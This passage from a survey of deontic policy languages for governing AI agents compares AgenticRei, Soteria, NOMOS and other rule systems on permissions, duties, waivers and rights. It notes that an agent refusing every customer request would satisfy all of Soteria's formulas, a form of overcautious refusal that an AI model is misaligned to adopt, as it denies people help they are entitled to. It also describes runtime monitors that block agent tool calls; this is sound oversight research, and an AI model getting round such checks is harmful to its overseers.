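*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the concepts. Its prototype, AgenticRei, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, waivers and priorities between rules. In one example, an agent may not make a large payment on its own, but a higher-priority permission allows the payment if the treasury has approved it.

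Permissions can also carry duties. For example, an agent may be allowed to install software but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. Joshi and colleagues point out that Rego and Cedar, two languages companies use for access rules, have no construct for such a duty. AgenticRei reaches each decision in under 10 milliseconds, but Joshi and colleagues haven't tested it on benchmark tasks. *PolicyKG* (2026) also keeps obligation, permission and prohibition separate when it translates institutions' policies.

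The rules in Soteria, NOMOS and the car assistant handle rights less well, because they do not represent the person to whom a duty is owed. A customer who meets the airline's conditions may be entitled to cancel, but Soteria's formulas specify only when the agent must not cancel. All 98 formulas restrict the agent's tool calls, so an agent that refused every request without calling a tool would satisfy them all. One could tell only from its success rate that it had turned away customers it should have helped.

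The customer's confirmation is a power in Hohfeld's sense, because saying "yes" lifts a prohibition on the agent. NOMOS treats it as a precondition like any other. AgenticRei comes closer to representing rights, since its duty to notify names the security officer as the person the agent owes it to. But its example of a waiver depends on the kind of customer, not on a decision by the authority that would have received the report, so it doesn't represent a right-holder's power to release someone from a duty.

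Duties that arise after a breach are also rare, partly because a monitor that blocks a forbidden call prevents the breach. Blocking doesn't help when the agent fails to do something in time. The car assistant's rule still applies after its trigger, so an assistant that has left the windows open still has to close them, but this is the original duty performed late. AgenticRei sets a deadline for each duty and alerts someone if the agent misses it. If a program doing the doctor's job failed to inform Avery in time, a system like this could alert someone, but the builder would still have to write a separate rule for what the program does next.
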